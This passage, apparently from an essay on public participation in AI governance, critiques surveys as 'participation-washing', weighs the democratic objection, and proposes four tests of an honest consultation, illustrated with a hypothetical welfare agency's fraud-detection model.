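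Tahaei and colleagues are therefore right about the emphasis. But the survey is a weak example of participation-washing, because Google said it wanted to understand public attitudes and did not claim that respondents had helped develop its AI. Ipsos gave a more balanced summary on its own website, which mentioned people's concerns as well as their optimism.

When the second study came out, Ipsos (2025) announced a "significant positive shift" in people's thoughts about AI. But that study covered 21 countries instead of 17, and adding countries can change an average without anyone changing their opinion. A fair comparison would use only the countries in both studies. The same caution applies to the next survey, in autumn 2025, which according to Ipsos (2026) included Canada, Ireland, Italy and South Korea, none of which were in the first survey.

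### Whether any participation is better than none

Three of the researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than none. One said that in practice "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and that getting "80% closer" to something was a win. Another saw a place for lighter methods, such as surveys, for people who did not want to keep attending workshops. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* argues more broadly that technologists and policymakers have paid too little attention to the public's views and need to understand the public to achieve their own goals.

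The interviewees were judging their own projects, and nobody had checked how accurate the 80% figure was. Birhane and colleagues warn that the benefits of participation are often gradual and hard to measure, so the lack of a measurement doesn't show that two hours achieved nothing. But the only evidence that they achieved anything is the organisers' own account.

Critics reply that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit people, mislead decision-makers or crowd out something better. Exploitation is the least serious of these worries when a survey pays well. But respondents also lend the agency their support, and a claimant who objected to the error rate might be angry if the agency counted her among the people who helped shape the model.

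Misleading results can do more harm than no results. Tahaei and colleagues cite research on British surveys that were described as nationally representative. One survey put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%, but there was no such gap for the majority who identified as European. In a city with 10,000 Bangladeshi women, those rates would mean 100 smokers or 600. An official who had seen only the 1% figure could have cancelled a programme that hundreds of women needed, whereas an official with no figure might have tried to find out the rate.

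The same thing could happen to claimants. Suppose the agency plans to have a caseworker check every flag before it stops anyone's payments. A survey then finds that 85% of claimants are satisfied with the model, mostly because it has never flagged them, and the agency cancels the checks to save money. Honest claimants whom the model flags would have been better off without the survey.

Participation can also crowd out alternatives. Birhane and colleagues describe critics who see the enthusiasm for participation as a form of tyranny because it displaces approaches to fairness that would work better. An agency that has just paid for a survey might refuse to meet a claimants' association, saying it already knows what claimants think.

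Much of this disagreement arises because defenders and critics compare surveys with different alternatives. The defenders are right that even a little influence is a gain when the organiser would otherwise have asked nobody, the answers are accurate enough for the decision, and the survey leaves people free to object in other ways. The critics are right when the survey replaces a meeting, an appeal or an independent check that would have protected people better, or when officials trust a misleading result more than they would have trusted their own guesses. An organiser who says a survey was better than nothing should therefore also say what would have happened without it.

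### The democratic objection

Birhane and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if every survey were accurate. They argue that citizens in a democracy have a right to shape the practices that govern their lives, and that decision-makers are accountable to them. A company can choose who takes part in its exercises and stop running them whenever it likes. Birhane and colleagues conclude that participatory activities run by private organisations "cannot stand in for democratic politics", and that organisers should not try to make them do so.

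Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues, among other things, that the call rests on weak grounds and that broad participation duplicates what existing institutions do and takes a lot of resources. He would rather make the institutions that already govern us more democratic.

This objection has little force against a survey that only informs the agency's decision, because elected politicians still answer for the result. It matters more for stronger forms of participation. If 12 claimants on a committee could veto the fraud model, unelected people would be deciding for every other claimant and for taxpayers. There may be good reasons to give them a veto anyway, but someone with democratic authority should make that choice.

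The objection does apply when a company treats survey results as permission. OpenAI hoped that its 2025 exercise would make the way it shapes its models more legitimate, and Google presented 78% agreement as a public desire for shared oversight. A poll can show what people think, but it cannot authorise a company to act on their behalf, because respondents have no way to withdraw their support or remove the people in charge. A company that treats a poll as permission expects too much of participation, and it would be making the same mistake if it had held workshops instead.

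Existing institutions also leave gaps. Bondre writes that the EU AI Act's provisions on risk management and on assessing the impact on people's rights do not explicitly require participation. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of regulation to encourage participation, and two suggested learning from the US process for approving medical devices, which they said requires companies to involve patients. One warned that companies would look for ways around any rules. Until such rules exist, a company that gives up surveys still makes its decisions itself instead of handing them to voters, but with less information.

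### Four tests of an honest consultation

Since surveys can inform a decision or merely decorate it, outsiders need a way to tell which has happened. They can't read the organisers' minds, but they can check four things:

1. **The decision was still open.** One can compare the date of the survey with the dates of contracts, budgets and launches.
2. **The sponsor promised to respond.** The promise should be public, have a deadline and come before anyone has seen the answers.
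3. **The sponsor published what changed.** Readers need the original plan, the final one, and the reasons for rejecting any major request.
4. **The claims match what happened.** One can compare the announcement with the questionnaire and the full results.

Carnegie California (2025) gives a good example of the last test. Its team held workshops to collect suggestions for a survey from policy experts and from advisers in government, universities, industry and civil society. It stated that its own team "solely determined" the methods, questions and content, when it could easily have written that all these people had designed the survey together. Only the last test really applies to Google's survey, because Google did not present it as a consultation on a particular decision. Google passes in describing the survey's purpose but does less well in summarising the results.

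The tests apply as follows to two versions of the claimants' survey with the same questions, 600 people and £5 fee.

| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Open decision | The agency signed the contract in January and ran the survey in March | The agency runs the survey in March and will not sign before September |
| Promise to respond | None | In February, the agency promises to answer the main findings by June |
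| Published changes | None | The agency flags fewer claims but keeps using data on missed appointments, and explains both decisions |
| Accurate claims | "Claimants helped to shape the model" | "600 claimants answered our questions, and we made the decision" |

The first version fails every test, while the second passes them all even though the agency wrote the questions and claimants had no vote. Arnstein would still have called the second version consultation, but claimants would know what their answers had changed, and nobody would have said they supported something they opposed.

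The second version would add little in fees or staff time. Its main drawback is the delay, because the agency has to read the answers before it signs. If the supplier's discount ends in April, waiting could be expensive, and the agency might reasonably sign first. It could still run an honest survey about decisions the contract leaves open, such as how many claims to flag or whether to keep paying people during a check, as long as it told claimants that it had already bought the model.

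An agency could still cheat by publishing a deliberately harsh plan in February, with far more flags than it wanted, so that it could appear to give way in June. Claimants would be more likely to notice if the agency also had to publish its earlier drafts.
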